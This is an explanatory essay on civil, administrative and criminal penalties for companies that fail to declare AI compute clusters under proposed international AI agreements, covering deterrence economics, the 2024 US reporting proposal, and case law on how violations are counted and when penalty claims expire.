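# Civil and Administrative Penalties for Companies That Fail to Declare Compute Clusters

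## The duty to declare a compute cluster, and the ways to breach it

A compute cluster is a set of AI chips that share a building or a network and can work on one task. Companies use clusters to train AI models and run them for customers. Some proposals for international AI agreements would require every state to keep a register of the large clusters on its territory, which it can complete only if the companies running the clusters report what they have. A declaration is a company's report to its government of a cluster's location and contents, and the operator is the company that must file it. Penalties in national law for failing to declare give operators a reason to file on time and truthfully.

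The treaty duty has only been proposed so far, so evidence about penalties comes mostly from other reporting duties, such as those for chemicals, nuclear material, exports and large online platforms. The running example is an invented company with a turnover (total annual revenue) of $400 billion that hides a cluster equivalent to 120,000 NVIDIA H100 data-centre chips for two years.

### Why an agreement would count chips

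An agreement on AI needs to regulate something that inspectors can find and measure. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, gives the usual reasons for choosing computing power. Training a large model requires facilities that use a great deal of electricity, so outsiders can detect them. States can use export controls and licences to keep advanced chips from a buyer. The number of arithmetic operations in a training run can be measured, and it roughly indicates what the resulting model can do. Data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to govern in this way.

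Ansari also points out a catch. The EU, the United States and Britain have all relied on computing figures that the companies themselves report, and none of the three has built an independent technical means of checking them. Where a government cannot check a figure, its main hold on the company is the prospect of a penalty if the truth comes out. (How often the truth about a hidden cluster would come out is a separate problem.)

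Chips differ in computing power, so a register needs a common unit, usually the H100-equivalent, which is the computing capacity of one H100 chip. An H100 performs 495 trillion multiply-and-add steps a second on 16-bit numbers. Each step counts as two operations, which makes 990 trillion operations a second. Multiplying 990 by the 16 bits gives the chip a rating of 15,840. A chip with twice that rating counts as two H100-equivalents, so an operator can't lower a cluster's count by buying fewer, stronger chips with the same total rating.

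### The register in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a full draft agreement with commentary, published in November 2025 by the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI argues for halting work towards AI that surpasses humans at every cognitive task. The draft proposes a coalition led by the United States and China. It would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations and supervise those between 10^22 and 10^24. Scher and colleagues describe these numbers as guesses and admit that they know little international law.

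The draft covers any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers add up to more than 25 gigabits a second, or if a network lets them share a workload. Two eight-chip H100 servers in one building total exactly 16 and are not covered, but adding a third would bring all three under the rule. Scher and colleagues derived the threshold from the training limits. At a realistic but optimistic rate of use, 16 H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 reaches 10^24 in 10,000 seconds, or under three hours. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident.

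Article V requires each state to give the coalition's technical body a register of covered clusters within 120 days of the agreement's entry into force. The register must list each cluster's location, the type and quantity of its chips, their serial numbers or other identifiers where these exist, and the interconnects that link the chips. The state must then supply an updated register at least every 90 days. It must also announce any planned transfer of AI chips 14 days ahead and wait for approval. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel version for readers of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same threshold and 120-day deadline but replaces the coalition with an international agency that has a 15-member council. This makes little difference to an operator, which would report to its own government either way.

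All of these duties fall on states. Companies are not parties to treaties, and in most countries a court could not fine them for breaking one. Each state would therefore need an implementing act, a national law that turns its treaty duties into duties for companies. Scher and colleagues assume that states would pass such laws. In an appendix on finding chips, they write that everyone with a cluster above the threshold must declare it to the domestic authorities, and they cite as a precedent the American statute that implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention.

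Their timetable would make governments rely heavily on those declarations. They expect governments to find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by day 10 and those above 100 by day 100, but finding the clusters between 16 and 100 to take up to two years. The complete register is due on day 120, so a state would have to vouch to its rivals for the smaller clusters based on what its companies had chosen to report.

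Article V sets no penalty for an operator who hides a cluster. Article IX, by contrast, obliges each state to penalise researchers and organisations that carry out restricted research. The penalties must be proportionate to the violation and heavy enough to deter, and states must amend their statutes if necessary. The commentary cites the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which treasonous disclosure of nuclear secrets could bring the death penalty. Article XI lets the coalition's council respond to a violation by demanding extra monitoring or the surrender of hardware, or by calling for sanctions, but these measures are aimed at the state.

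The omission looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice, because a state can hardly "ensure" that every cluster is declared without some sanction. Still, a government that wanted to shelter its own companies could pass an implementing act with a token fine and claim to have complied. Copying the language of Article IX into Article V would mostly prevent this, although somebody would still have to decide what penalty is enough to deter companies.

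### Six ways to breach the duty

The simplest breach is when an operator never declares the cluster. If the register requires updates every 90 days, each later filing that omits the cluster is another breach.

Declaring a cluster late is more serious than filing most paperwork late, because in one week a cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete about sixty training runs of the smallest forbidden size. An implementing act would also have to set the operator's deadline far enough ahead of the state's for the government to compile and check the declarations it receives.

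An operator can declare a site but understate what it contains. If the company in the running example reported only 80,000 of its 120,000 chips, a visitor at the gate would still see a large data centre at the registered location. The company could claim that the missing chips were broken or retired. Scher and colleagues rule out this excuse by counting every such chip as working until the coalition's technical body has certified its destruction.

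A false declaration contains something the operator knows to be untrue, such as the serial numbers of chips that are in another country, or a slower network than the one installed. A careless count can make the register just as inaccurate as a lie, but most laws treat the two very differently, and an operator accused of lying will usually claim to have miscounted.

Failing to keep records is a breach that can hide other breaches. The MIRI draft allows the technical body to demand chain-of-custody papers for chip transfers, and MIRI expects governments to compare declarations with the sales records of chip makers and server vendors. An operator that has lost its purchase and transfer files leaves investigators with a discrepancy they cannot explain, and it may prefer a fine for bad bookkeeping to one for concealment. A law that punishes missing records more lightly than false ones therefore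 gives operators a reason to destroy their records.

The sixth breach is dividing a holding so that each part stays below the threshold. Article V forbids states from splitting up, concealing or reassigning chips for this purpose, and an implementing act would have to repeat the ban for companies. A higher threshold makes this breach more tempting. At 16 H100-equivalents, the company in the standing example would need 7,500 separate sites, no two of them linked for joint work. A threshold in the tens of thousands would make it practical to split the same chips between two buildings.

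### Civil, administrative and criminal penalties

A legislature can attach three kinds of penalty to these breaches: civil, administrative and criminal. A civil penalty is money the offender owes the state for breaking a law, without a criminal conviction. An administrative penalty is one that an agency imposes itself, and the company can usually challenge it in court. A fine that an agency imposes without a conviction can be both civil and administrative. A criminal penalty follows a prosecution and conviction, and for individuals it can include prison.

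The choice between civil and criminal penalties affects what the government has to prove. Criminal reporting offences commonly require wilfulness, so a prosecutor must show, to a higher standard of proof, what particular people in the company knew. A legislature can create a civil penalty that requires none of this, which makes it the only realistic response when a company missed a cluster because of an inventory error. If the company hid the cluster deliberately, both kinds of penalty are available.

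Some statutes provide both civil and criminal penalties. Public Law 94-472, a US statute from 1976 available on GovInfo, requires people to submit information to the government. Failure to comply carries a civil penalty, and wilful failure also carries a criminal fine of up to $10,000 and, for an individual, up to a year in prison. Any officer, director, employee or agent who knowingly takes part in a corporation's violation faces the same punishment. For a very rich company, the threat of prison for its directors is a stronger deterrent than a $10,000 fine.

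### The American proposal of 2024

The United States came close to adopting its own standing duty to declare compute clusters. In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Department of Commerce to make companies report any large computing cluster they acquired, developed or possessed, along with its location and total computing power. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security began in January 2024 with a compulsory survey of companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, powerful AI models. It then proposed a standing rule, which the Federal Register (2024), the government's official journal, published on 11 September.

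The rule would have covered clusters with a theoretical maximum above 10^20 operations a second whose machines were connected at more than 300 gigabits a second. At the H100's 16-bit speed, that is about 101,000 chips, or about 6,300 times the MIRI threshold. The proposal did not specify a number format, however, and an H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so the threshold could also be read as about 50,000 chips. The bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for clusters or for models, and that complying would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year.

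Companies would have emailed a notification every quarter, on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, covering what they had and what they planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent questions, and companies would have had 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete filing and seven days to clarify an answer. A company that dropped below the thresholds would have had to confirm this for seven quarters in a row before it could stop reporting. The question topics listed in the Federal Register text are the training of AI models, the security of their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), their safety tests and related risks. Oddly, the list omits the location and computing power of a cluster, which the executive order had expressly required, although the bureau could still have asked about other things.

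The hidden cluster in the running example would have exceeded the threshold by a fifth, measured at 16-bit speed. The proposed section did not ban splitting a cluster, so by the same measure the owner could have avoided the duty to declare by putting 60,000 chips in each of two halls and keeping every link between them at or below 300 gigabits a second.

It contained no penalty either. The Bureau of Industry and Security meant to insert it into Part 702 of its regulations, on industrial surveys, which already had a clause on failure to comply. In the version the bureau publishes for survey recipients, the civil remedies are a subpoena and, if the company ignores it, a court order to submit the survey. Neither costs the company anything beyond legal fees. An operator could hide a cluster, file when the subpoena arrived, and owe nothing for the time in between. The criminal penalty applies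 only to wilful failure and is a fine of up to $10,000, up to one year in prison, or both. The same maximum applies to anyone who wilfully discloses a company's confidential answers. The fine is plainly too small. At the 2025 price of H100s, the chips in the standing example would have cost about $3.75 billion, or 375,000 times the largest fine.

Another gap in the wording is that the penalty clause refers back to a duty on every person "who receives" a survey or other request for information. Under the proposed rule, the bureau would have sent its questions only after a company had emailed to notify it of a cluster, so a company that never did so would arguably never have received a request. The worst offenders would therefore have had the best technical defence, although a prosecutor might have got round it by relying on the Defense Production Act, the statute behind the regulation.

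Ansari records that the order behind the rule was revoked in January 2025, four months after the rule was proposed, so no court had to settle the point under that order. Ansari still treats the order as a useful precedent because it showed that this kind of reporting was administratively workable, but concedes that the reporting's accuracy remains untested against companies that try to evade it. The concession seems more important than the claim, because a compulsory survey of companies the government had already identified reveals little about those that would rather stay unknown. The revocation removed the instruction to use the Defense Production Act to demand reports on clusters, but left the power to demand them under the Act intact.

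## How large a fine must be to deter

A fine deters a company if hiding a cluster leaves it worse off, on average, than declaring the cluster. This approach comes from a 1968 essay by Becker, which Fleury (2019), in *Crime and Punishment (Becker 1968)*, counts among the first papers to apply economics to crime and law enforcement. In a reprint of the essay, *Crime and Punishment*, Becker (1974) assumes that a person commits an offence if it offers more expected utility (benefit averaged over the possible outcomes) than other uses of the same time and money. On this view, criminals have the same basic motives as everybody else but face different costs and benefits. The theory fits a company that has lawyers and can calculate expected outcomes fairly well, though it may not fit impulsive crimes such as bar fights.

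### Deriving the minimum fine

Becker writes an offender's expected utility as

pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y)

where Y is the income from the offence, f is the punishment expressed in money, p is the probability of conviction and U is the utility the offender gets from a sum of money.

Suppose that the company is risk-neutral, meaning that it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. Utility is then simply money. Let G be what the company gains by hiding a cluster instead of declaring it, and F the fine. The detection probability p is the chance that the authorities find the omission and prove it while they can still punish it. If they do, the company ends up with G − F. If they don't, it keeps G. Its average result is

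p(G − F) + (1 − p)G = G − pF

Declaring the cluster gives a result of zero on this scale, so hiding stops being profitable once pF is at least as large as G. The minimum fine is therefore

F ≥ G/p

This applies when the company keeps its gain after paying the fine. If the state confiscates the gain as well, a company that the authorities catch ends up with −F, and its average result is (1 − p)G − pF. The minimum fine becomes

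F ≥ G(1 − p)/p

which is lower by exactly G. At these minimums the company is indifferent between hiding and declaring, so an actual fine should be somewhat higher.

The company in the standing example, which has a turnover of $400 billion, misses eight quarterly declarations in two years. Its gain is whatever it earns or saves by keeping its hidden chips off the register. The $3.75 billion it spent on the chips doesn't count towards the gain, because it could have bought the same chips and declared them. Under the MIRI draft, the gain could be substantial, because large clusters could operate only in monitored facilities, where inspectors would at first have continuing physical access to the chips. By hiding a cluster, the company would avoid the inspectors and could carry out forbidden training that put it ahead of its rivals.

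The table assumes a gain of $1 billion. Both the gain and the detection probabilities are assumptions chosen for illustration.

| Detection probability | Minimum fine if the company keeps the gain | Minimum fine if the state also takes the gain | Fine as a share of turnover, if the company keeps the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | $2 billion | $1 billion | 0.5% |
| 0.25 | $4 billion | $3 billion | 1% |
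| 0.1 | $10 billion | $9 billion | 2.5% |
| 0.02 | $50 billion | $49 billion | 12.5% |

Confiscating the gain halves the necessary fine when the authorities catch half of offenders, but reduces it by only 2% when they catch one in fifty. The necessary fine also grows in proportion to the gain. If the hidden cluster earned its owner $10 billion, the minimum fine at a detection rate of one in fifty would be $500 billion, more than the company's turnover.

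These probabilities cover the whole episode, so a detection probability of 0.1 over eight quarters corresponds to a chance of about 1.3% in each quarter. A fine also deters less if it is delayed. If the company discounts future money at 10% a year, a $10 billion fine that it expects to pay in five years is equivalent to $6.2 billion today. The authorities would need to charge $16.1 billion to make up for the delay.

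Only the product of p and F matters to a risk-neutral offender, so a government could in theory employ very few inspectors and threaten enormous fines. Becker draws this conclusion because catching offenders requires police and courts, whereas a fine moves money from one party to another and costs society almost nothing apart from collection. But he also mentions that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the punishment is very severe. In that case, raising F lowers p, and the product may not rise.

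The conclusion also depends on the offender's attitude to risk. A given percentage increase in p deters people who like risk more than the same percentage increase in F, and the reverse holds for people who dislike risk. Becker cites American data on seven felonies in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect, and infers that these offenders liked risk. But people who commit felonies such as murder and car theft are a poor guide to how data-centre owners behave. Shareholders with money in many companies are probably close to risk-neutral about a fine on one of them, but executives who think they are in a race for a decisive technology might gamble.

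### Fines based on gain and fines based on harm

A legislature could instead base the fine on the harm an offence does. Polinsky and Shavell (1993), in *Should Liability Be Based on the Harm to the Victim*, generally favour this because courts make mistakes. Suppose an offender gains $1,000 and the court, estimating the gain at $950, fines that amount. The offender keeps $50, however large the harm. If the court bases the fine on harm, it can greatly underestimate a large harm and still take more than $1,000.

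Polinsky and Shavell illustrate the point with an imaginary population of a million people, whose gains and harms each range evenly from $1 to $100. With perfect information, gain-based and harm-based penalties both lead to total gains minus harms of $16.665 million. They then let the court's estimates be wrong by up to $1 and assume that people know the error before they act. Gain-based penalties reduce the total by 32%, while harm-based penalties reduce it by less than 1%. Even if the court can be wrong by up to $25 about harm and only $1 about gain, harm-based penalties reduce the total by 4%.

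The running example is just as sensitive to small errors. If the authorities estimate the company's $1 billion gain at $950 million and multiply by ten because they expect to catch one offender in ten, the fine is $9.5 billion. The company pays $950 million on average and comes out $50 million ahead. An error in the probability of detection can matter much more. If the authorities actually catch only one offender in twenty, a fine of $10 billion costs the company an average of $500 million, half of what it gained.

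Harm would be a better basis for the fine if anyone could measure it. A hidden cluster may have spent two years answering customers' questions, causing no direct loss to anyone outside the company, or it may have trained a model of the kind that Scher and colleagues fear could lead to human extinction. If a court believed that the cluster had created a one-in-10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster, the expected harm would be $1 billion. At one in 100, it would be $100 billion. These figures are invented, and a court would have little evidence for better ones. A rival state's loss of trust in the register is also a harm, perhaps the most likely one, but it has no market price.

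Penalizing a company only after harm occurs can also fail to deter it. Polinsky and Shavell consider an act that gains the offender $100 and has a 50% chance of causing $500 of harm. If he must give up the gain only when harm occurs, he expects to pay $50 and goes ahead. A penalty equal to the harm would cost him $250 on average and would stop him. With a dangerous AI model, the worst harms might leave no court to impose the penalty, so the law has to punish the failure to declare a cluster, whether or not harm follows.

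Economists also like harm-based penalties because they let an offender go ahead when the gain exceeds the harm. Becker looks for the level of crime that minimizes society's total loss, which is usually above zero. But a state that has promised its rivals a complete register can't accept any hidden clusters, so this advantage matters little here.

Polinsky and Shavell suggest a modified rule that seems more practical. The court would charge the gain plus a margin large enough to deter even if it had underestimated the gain. If the authorities thought the company had probably gained $1 billion but might have gained $2 billion, they would use the higher figure. At a detection probability of 0.1, the fine would be $20 billion, or 5% of turnover. Overcharging an operator that hid a cluster seems a smaller problem than leaving it with a profit, provided the law treats honest counting errors separately.

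### Companies that cannot pay and managers who do not

A fine deters only up to the amount the state can collect. Economists call this the judgment-proof problem. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) discusses it along with vicarious liability, which makes one party pay for what another has done.

A company with a turnover of $400 billion could probably pay a $10 billion fine, but it might own the cluster through a subsidiary with no other assets. Suppose the state can collect only the $3.75 billion that the chips cost. A 10% chance of losing that amount is an expected loss of $375 million, far less than the $1 billion gain, and raising the statutory maximum would not change this. The detection probability would have to reach about 27% before hiding the cluster stopped being profitable, and higher in practice because chips lose value as they age. An implementing act could avoid the problem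 by making the parent company liable for the subsidiary's fine. A larger fine can't do much to deter a small cloud provider with borrowed chips and no rich parent.

Even when a company can pay the fine, most of the loss falls on people other than those who decided to hide the cluster. For an executive who owns 0.1% of the shares, a $10 billion fine costs about $10 million, or $1 million on average if the detection probability is 0.1. The executive's share of the $1 billion gain is also $1 million. The expected loss and the gain are therefore equal for the executive, as they are for the company, and any bonus or promotion for winning the race makes hiding attractive again. The executive may also have sold the shares and left long before anyone finds the cluster.

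Prosecutors often don't charge company officers. *Jobs and Punishment*, a 2023 article on public attitudes to white-collar crime, gives Boeing, Wells Fargo and Purdue Pharma as examples of companies whose officers escaped criminal accountability. It reports that only 27% of leniency agreements with companies come with prosecutions of individuals, and cites evidence that penalties would deter best if they focused more on top individuals and less on fines for the company. A fine large enough to deter a company may therefore fail to deter its managers, which is one reason to add personal sanctions.

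### When companies treat the fine as a price

A small fine may encourage the behaviour it penalises, rather than deter it a little, as the argument so far has assumed. In *A Fine is a Price*, Gneezy and Rustichini (2000) studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, from January to June 1998. When parents arrived after the 16:00 closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children. The researchers recorded late arrivals for 20 weeks. In week 5, six randomly chosen centres announced a fine of 10 shekels (about $2.70) for each child whose parents came ten minutes late or more, and they cancelled it at the start of week 17. The other four centres introduced no fine.

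Before the fine, the six centres averaged eight late arrivals each per week. The average was about 16 while the fine applied and rose to nearly 19 in the four weeks after it ended. In the centres without a fine, the average fell from ten to about nine and then eight.

Gneezy and Rustichini attribute the result to what the parents learned from the fine. The contract gave the closing time but no penalty for lateness, so parents could imagine that a centre would do something serious, such as expel the child, if they came late too often. The fine showed them that the worst consequence was 10 shekels, less than a babysitter earned in an hour. Cancelling the fine didn't bring back their uncertainty, so they kept coming late.

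A token fine for an undeclared cluster could have the same effect. A company that had feared losing its licences or government contracts would learn that the penalty for hiding a cluster is a known sum it can afford. The analogy is imperfect because the parents were certain that the centre would notice their lateness, while an operator can hope that nobody finds the cluster. Gneezy and Rustichini don't claim that every fine works this way, and they suppose that a very large one would have stopped the late arrivals.

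*La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) examined 32 after-school centres in Asnières-sur-Seine, near Paris, which began fining late parents in January 2013. As the standard theory predicts, late pick-ups fell, from about 159 a month in 2012 to 96 in 2013, or by nearly 40%. The fine increased with both the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had consulted parents beforehand and explained the burden that lateness placed on staff. Because it combined these measures, it is impossible to tell how much each contributed. Still, this design is closer than a flat 10-shekel fine to what an implementing act needs, which is a fine that increases with the length of the breach and the offender's means, backed by a more severe penalty.

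### Penalties that encourage more hiding

A large fine can also give a company a reason to keep hiding its offence. Suppose the company in the standing example misses its first declaration and then considers confessing. If the law imposes the same $10 billion fine whether the company confesses or the authorities catch it, confessing costs $10 billion for certain, while silence costs an average of $1 billion at a detection probability of 0.1. The company will stay silent even if it has nothing more to gain from the cluster. A discount for confession would have to exceed 90% to make confessing less expensive than silence.

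A higher fine also gives companies reason to spend more on concealment. With a $10 billion fine, lowering the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.05 saves the company $500 million on average. With a $50 billion fine, it saves $2.5 billion. Suppose shell companies and a disguised power supply could achieve this reduction for $100 million. Under a $10 billion fine, the company would then gain $1 billion, expect to pay $500 million in fines and spend $100 million on concealment, leaving $400 million. The fine that was just large enough at a detection probability of 0.1 is now much too small. Doubling it to $20 billion would restore the balance, but would also make further concealment more valuable. Governments can stop this escalation only by making concealment harder as well as more expensive.

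Finally, the fine for failing to declare a cluster should be lower than the penalty for using it in a forbidden training run. If hiding the chips already brings the highest penalty a company can face, the company faces no further penalty for using them in such a run.

### Evidence on corporate deterrence

Research on actual companies gives only modest support to the idea that punishment deters. Simpson, Rorie and colleagues (2014) describe their review, *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, as the first systematic one on the subject. They count civil and administrative offences as corporate crime, and give failure to submit a report to a regulator as an example of a fairly minor "technical" violation. They divided the evidence into 40 possible categories by type of intervention, study design, and whether the study looked at individuals, companies or places. They had enough data to calculate an average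 effect for 19 of these.

Most of these averages suggested deterrence but were not statistically significant, and some suggested more offending. There was more data on punitive sanctions than on new laws, but it still showed few significant effects. The less rigorous studies tended to find deterrence more often, so the true effects may be even weaker than the averages. The published abstract of *Corporate Crime Deterrence*, which reports 106 studies, rates the overall quality of the evidence as low.

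Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues (2016) analysed 80 effect sizes from 58 studies in *What Works?*. Among interventions used alone, only regulatory policy, which includes inspections, significantly deterred companies, and not in every type of study. Combinations of interventions consistently and significantly affected both companies and individuals. Schell-Busey and colleagues recommend regular inspections with some cooperation or education for the industry, and expect a mix of measures to work best.

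These findings don't establish that certainty deters companies and severity doesn't. Inspections raise the chance of detection and fines raise the penalty, but the punitive sanctions in *Corporate Crime Deterrence* include the likelihood of prosecution as well as fines and arrests, which mixes certainty with severity. Simpson and colleagues also point out that corporate offenders usually face a low risk of detection and that fines are often smaller than the harm. Under the formula F ≥ G/p, such fines should fail to deter, so their poor record isn't good evidence about a fine of $10 billion.

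The evidence for crime in general is more favourable. *What Deters Crime?* (2016) describes a meta-analysis of 700 studies that on the whole supported a deterrent effect of legal sanctions. Corporate crime is harder to study. *Protocol for corporate crime deterrence* (Schell-Busey, Rorie and Simpson, 2020) notes that the United States has no national database of corporate offences and no systematic way to estimate how many go undetected, and that most research consists of case studies of sensational events. In *Using meta-analysis under conditions of definitional ambiguity*, Rorie, Alper and colleagues (2018) used their own data on corporate deterrence to show that pooling studies is problematic when the underlying concept is so loosely defined. An average across price-fixing, pollution and workplace accidents may be a poor guide to undeclared data centres.

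Besides the evidence from the meta-analyses, another argument for inspections is that they reduce the fine needed to deter. In the running example, raising the detection probability from 0.1 to 0.25 lowers the minimum fine from $10 billion to $4 billion. A court would probably be more willing to impose the smaller fine, and a subsidiary that owned little besides the chips could come close to paying it.

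## What counts as a violation, and how violations are counted

A company can be fined $4 billion or $10 billion for hiding one cluster only if the implementing act defines its offences so that the penalties can add up to that much. The drafters must decide what state of mind the agency has to prove, what counts as one violation, how long the agency has to act, and whether missing paperwork is an offence in itself. The definition of one violation can by itself change the maximum fine by a factor of 120,000.

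### Strict liability, negligence and wilfulness

Suppose a law like the 2024 American proposal sets the threshold at about 101,000 H100s. The company in the running example has put 60,000 chips in each of two halls, and the link between the halls is fast enough to make them one cluster. When the agency finds out, the company says it thought the threshold applied to each hall separately.

This excuse fails under strict liability, which doesn't depend on intent or carelessness. The agency has to prove only that the halls formed one cluster and that the company didn't declare it. Under a negligence standard, the agency must normally also show that a reasonably careful company would have read the rule correctly. It might point out that nobody consulted a lawyer or asked the agency before spending $3.75 billion on chips. Under a wilfulness standard, the agency typically has to show that somebody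 responsible knew the halls counted as one cluster and chose not to declare it, and it will probably lose without an incriminating email or a witness.

A law that punishes only wilful breaches gives executives a reason not to ask what the rule means. The American act on chemical weapons, in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, has this weakness, because even its civil penalty for failing to submit a report requires wilfulness. But strict liability could mean a fine of billions for a mistake that competent lawyers might also have made, and judges may resist imposing such a fine.

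American customs law instead sets the penalty by the importer's degree of fault. The U.S. Code's *Title 19—Customs Duties* forbids importers to bring in goods through false statements or omissions, and sets separate maximum penalties and burdens of proof for fraud, gross negligence and negligence. The law firm Great Lakes Customs Law, in *Customs penalties for fraud, negligence, and gross negligence*, defines negligence as a failure to exercise reasonable care, gross negligence as actual knowledge or wanton disregard, and fraud as a voluntary and intentional violation. The table gives the maximums for violations that don't affect customs duty, the closest parallel to an undeclared cluster. The last column applies them to the chips in the standing example, using their purchase price as their value.

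| Level of fault | Who must prove what | Maximum penalty | Applied to $3.75 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | The government proves the act or omission; the company must prove it was not negligent | 20% of the goods' value | $750 million |
| Gross negligence | The government proves every element | 40% of the goods' value | $1.5 billion |
| Fraud | The government proves the violation by clear and convincing evidence | The goods' full value | $3.75 billion |

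The negligence tier would work well against the company with two halls. Once the agency had proved the link and the missing declaration, the company would have to prove that it had taken reasonable care. That seems fair, since the company holds the emails and the legal advice. According to Great Lakes Customs Law, most first-time errors in classifying or valuing goods count as negligence. Misreading the definition of a cluster probably would too.

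The amounts are too low, however. Suppose the authorities catch one offender in ten but can prove intent in only half of those cases. The company then has a 5% chance of paying the fraud fine and a 5% chance of paying the negligence fine. To offset a gain of $1 billion, the two fines must total $20 billion. The customs maximums total $4.5 billion, so the expected loss is only $225 million. An implementing act could copy the tiers, but the fine for deliberate concealment would have to be several times the value of the chips.

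### One violation or 120,000

Statutes often set a maximum penalty "for each violation" without defining what one violation is. The table applies each way of counting to the standing example, treating each chip as one H100-equivalent. It shows the total penalty at $10,000 per violation and the penalty per violation needed to reach $10 billion, the minimum fine that would offset a $1 billion gain with a one-in-ten chance of detection.

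| Unit | Violations | Total at $10,000 each | Amount per violation needed for $10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster | 1 | $10,000 | $10 billion |
| Missed report | 8 | $80,000 | $1.25 billion |
| Day | 730 | $7.3 million | $13.7 million |
| Chip | 120,000 | $1.2 billion | $83,333 |

The unit used to count violations also affects what a company does after it decides to break the law. If the fine is per cluster, hiding the cluster for another year costs nothing extra. A fine per day gives the company a reason to stop, but only if the daily fine exceeds the daily gain. A company that gains $1 billion over two years gains about $1.4 million a day. A fine per report is the same whether the company leaves out 40 chips or 40,000. A fine per chip gives the company a reason to declare at least some of its chips, and it grows with the size of the cluster, as the gain probably does. The law should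 count these chips in H100-equivalents, as the register would.

Drafters who want one failure to report to count as many violations have to say so plainly. The American government lost on this point in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bittner v. United States* (2023). The Bank Secrecy Act requires Americans with more than $10,000 in foreign accounts to file an annual report, and it sets a maximum penalty of $10,000 for a violation that isn't wilful. Alexandru Bittner didn't know about the duty and failed to file proper reports for five years. Each report should have covered between 51 and 61 accounts, for a total of 272 entries over the five years. The government treated each entry as a separate violation and demanded $2.72 million, while Bittner argued that he had committed one violation per report and owed at most $50,000.

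The Court sided with Bittner by five votes to four. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, started from the section that creates the duty to file reports, which never uses the word "account". He reasoned that a person either files a report that meets the requirements or doesn't, so a report is a single violation whether it has one mistake or fifty. Congress had also tied the penalty for wilful violations to individual accounts. The maximum for wilfully failing to report an account is $100,000 or half its balance, whichever is greater. The majority inferred that Congress had deliberately left similar words out of the rule for honest mistakes.

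Gorsuch also showed that counting by account would produce odd results. Somebody who innocently failed to report one account containing $10 million would owe at most $10,000, while somebody who failed to report a dozen accounts containing $10,001 in total could owe $120,000. The criminal section of the act also uses the word "violation", so if the government was right, a wilful offender with Bittner's accounts could face 1,360 years in prison instead of 25. Gorsuch added, in a part of the opinion that only Justice Jackson joined, that courts should resolve doubts about a penalty in favour of the person who has to pay it.

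Justice Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought it more natural to treat each unreported account as a separate violation. She noted that Bittner had held as much as $16 million abroad. The four votes suggest that the government's position wasn't absurd, but the government still lost 98% of its penalty.

If an implementing act allowed "up to $10,000 for any violation" of a duty to file quarterly declarations, a court that followed *Bittner* would probably find eight violations and a maximum fine of $80,000. A requirement that each declaration list the chips' serial numbers wouldn't help the agency much, since the Bank Secrecy Act also prescribes what a report must contain. The agency might try to increase the count by demanding a separate declaration for every building. The government raised a similar possibility in *Bittner*, but the U.S. Supreme Court didn't decide whether the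 Treasury could require a separate report for each account. It would be safer for the legislature to define in the act what counts as one violation.

Distinguishing honest from wilful violations, as the Bank Secrecy Act does, could also be useful. An honest omission would cost a fixed sum per report, while a wilful one could cost up to half the value of the undeclared chips. In the standing example, the wilful penalty could reach $1.875 billion per report, or $15 billion for all eight if the chips kept their price. That total would be enough if the agency could prove intent every time it found a hidden cluster, but not if it could do so only half the time.

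The Bank Secrecy Act bases the maximum penalty on the account balance at the time of the violation, so somebody who withdraws $1 million just before the filing deadline and then wilfully fails to report the account faces a maximum of $100,000. Under the same rule, an operator could reduce its fine by moving its chips to another site the day before a declaration was due. The fine should instead depend on the largest number of chips the operator held at any time during the quarter.

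### When the time for a penalty runs out

Even a well-defined violation goes unpunished if the agency finds it too late. Unless Congress sets a different limit, the US government must begin a civil penalty case within five years of the date the claim "first accrued". In *Gabelli v. SEC* (2013, reproduced by FindLaw), the Supreme Court considered whether a fraud claim accrues when the fraud happens or when the government discovers it.

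In April 2008, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American investment markets, sued two managers of a mutual fund. It accused them of secretly letting one investor profit at the expense of others between 1999 and August 2002, so the alleged scheme had ended more than five years before the suit. The Court unanimously rejected the SEC's argument that the five years should start when the agency discovered the fraud or reasonably could have, as they often do for private victims of fraud.

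Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a private victim has no cause to look for fraud every day, but the SEC exists to look for it and can demand records, subpoena witnesses and pay informants. He added that penalties punish people instead of compensating victims, and quoted an 1805 opinion in which Chief Justice Marshall wrote that allowing penalty cases after any length of time would be "utterly repugnant to the genius of our laws". Roberts also argued that courts would struggle to decide when an agency with hundreds of employees "knew" something.

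Some of this reasoning doesn't fit undeclared clusters well. The SEC can inspect the books of investment advisers it knows about, but an agency that keeps a register of clusters may not know that a hidden one exists. However, the Court was interpreting a general statute and left Congress free to write a different rule.

Under the general rule, if each missed report is a separate violation, the claims against the company in the standing example expire one by one, starting five years after the first deadline. An agency that found the cluster five years and ten months after that deadline would have lost four of the eight claims, and after six years and nine months it would have lost them all. If the law treats the whole concealment as one violation that was complete on the first deadline, the only claim expires five years after that date. A company that had hidden its cluster for six years could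 then be safe from a penalty even though it was still hiding it.

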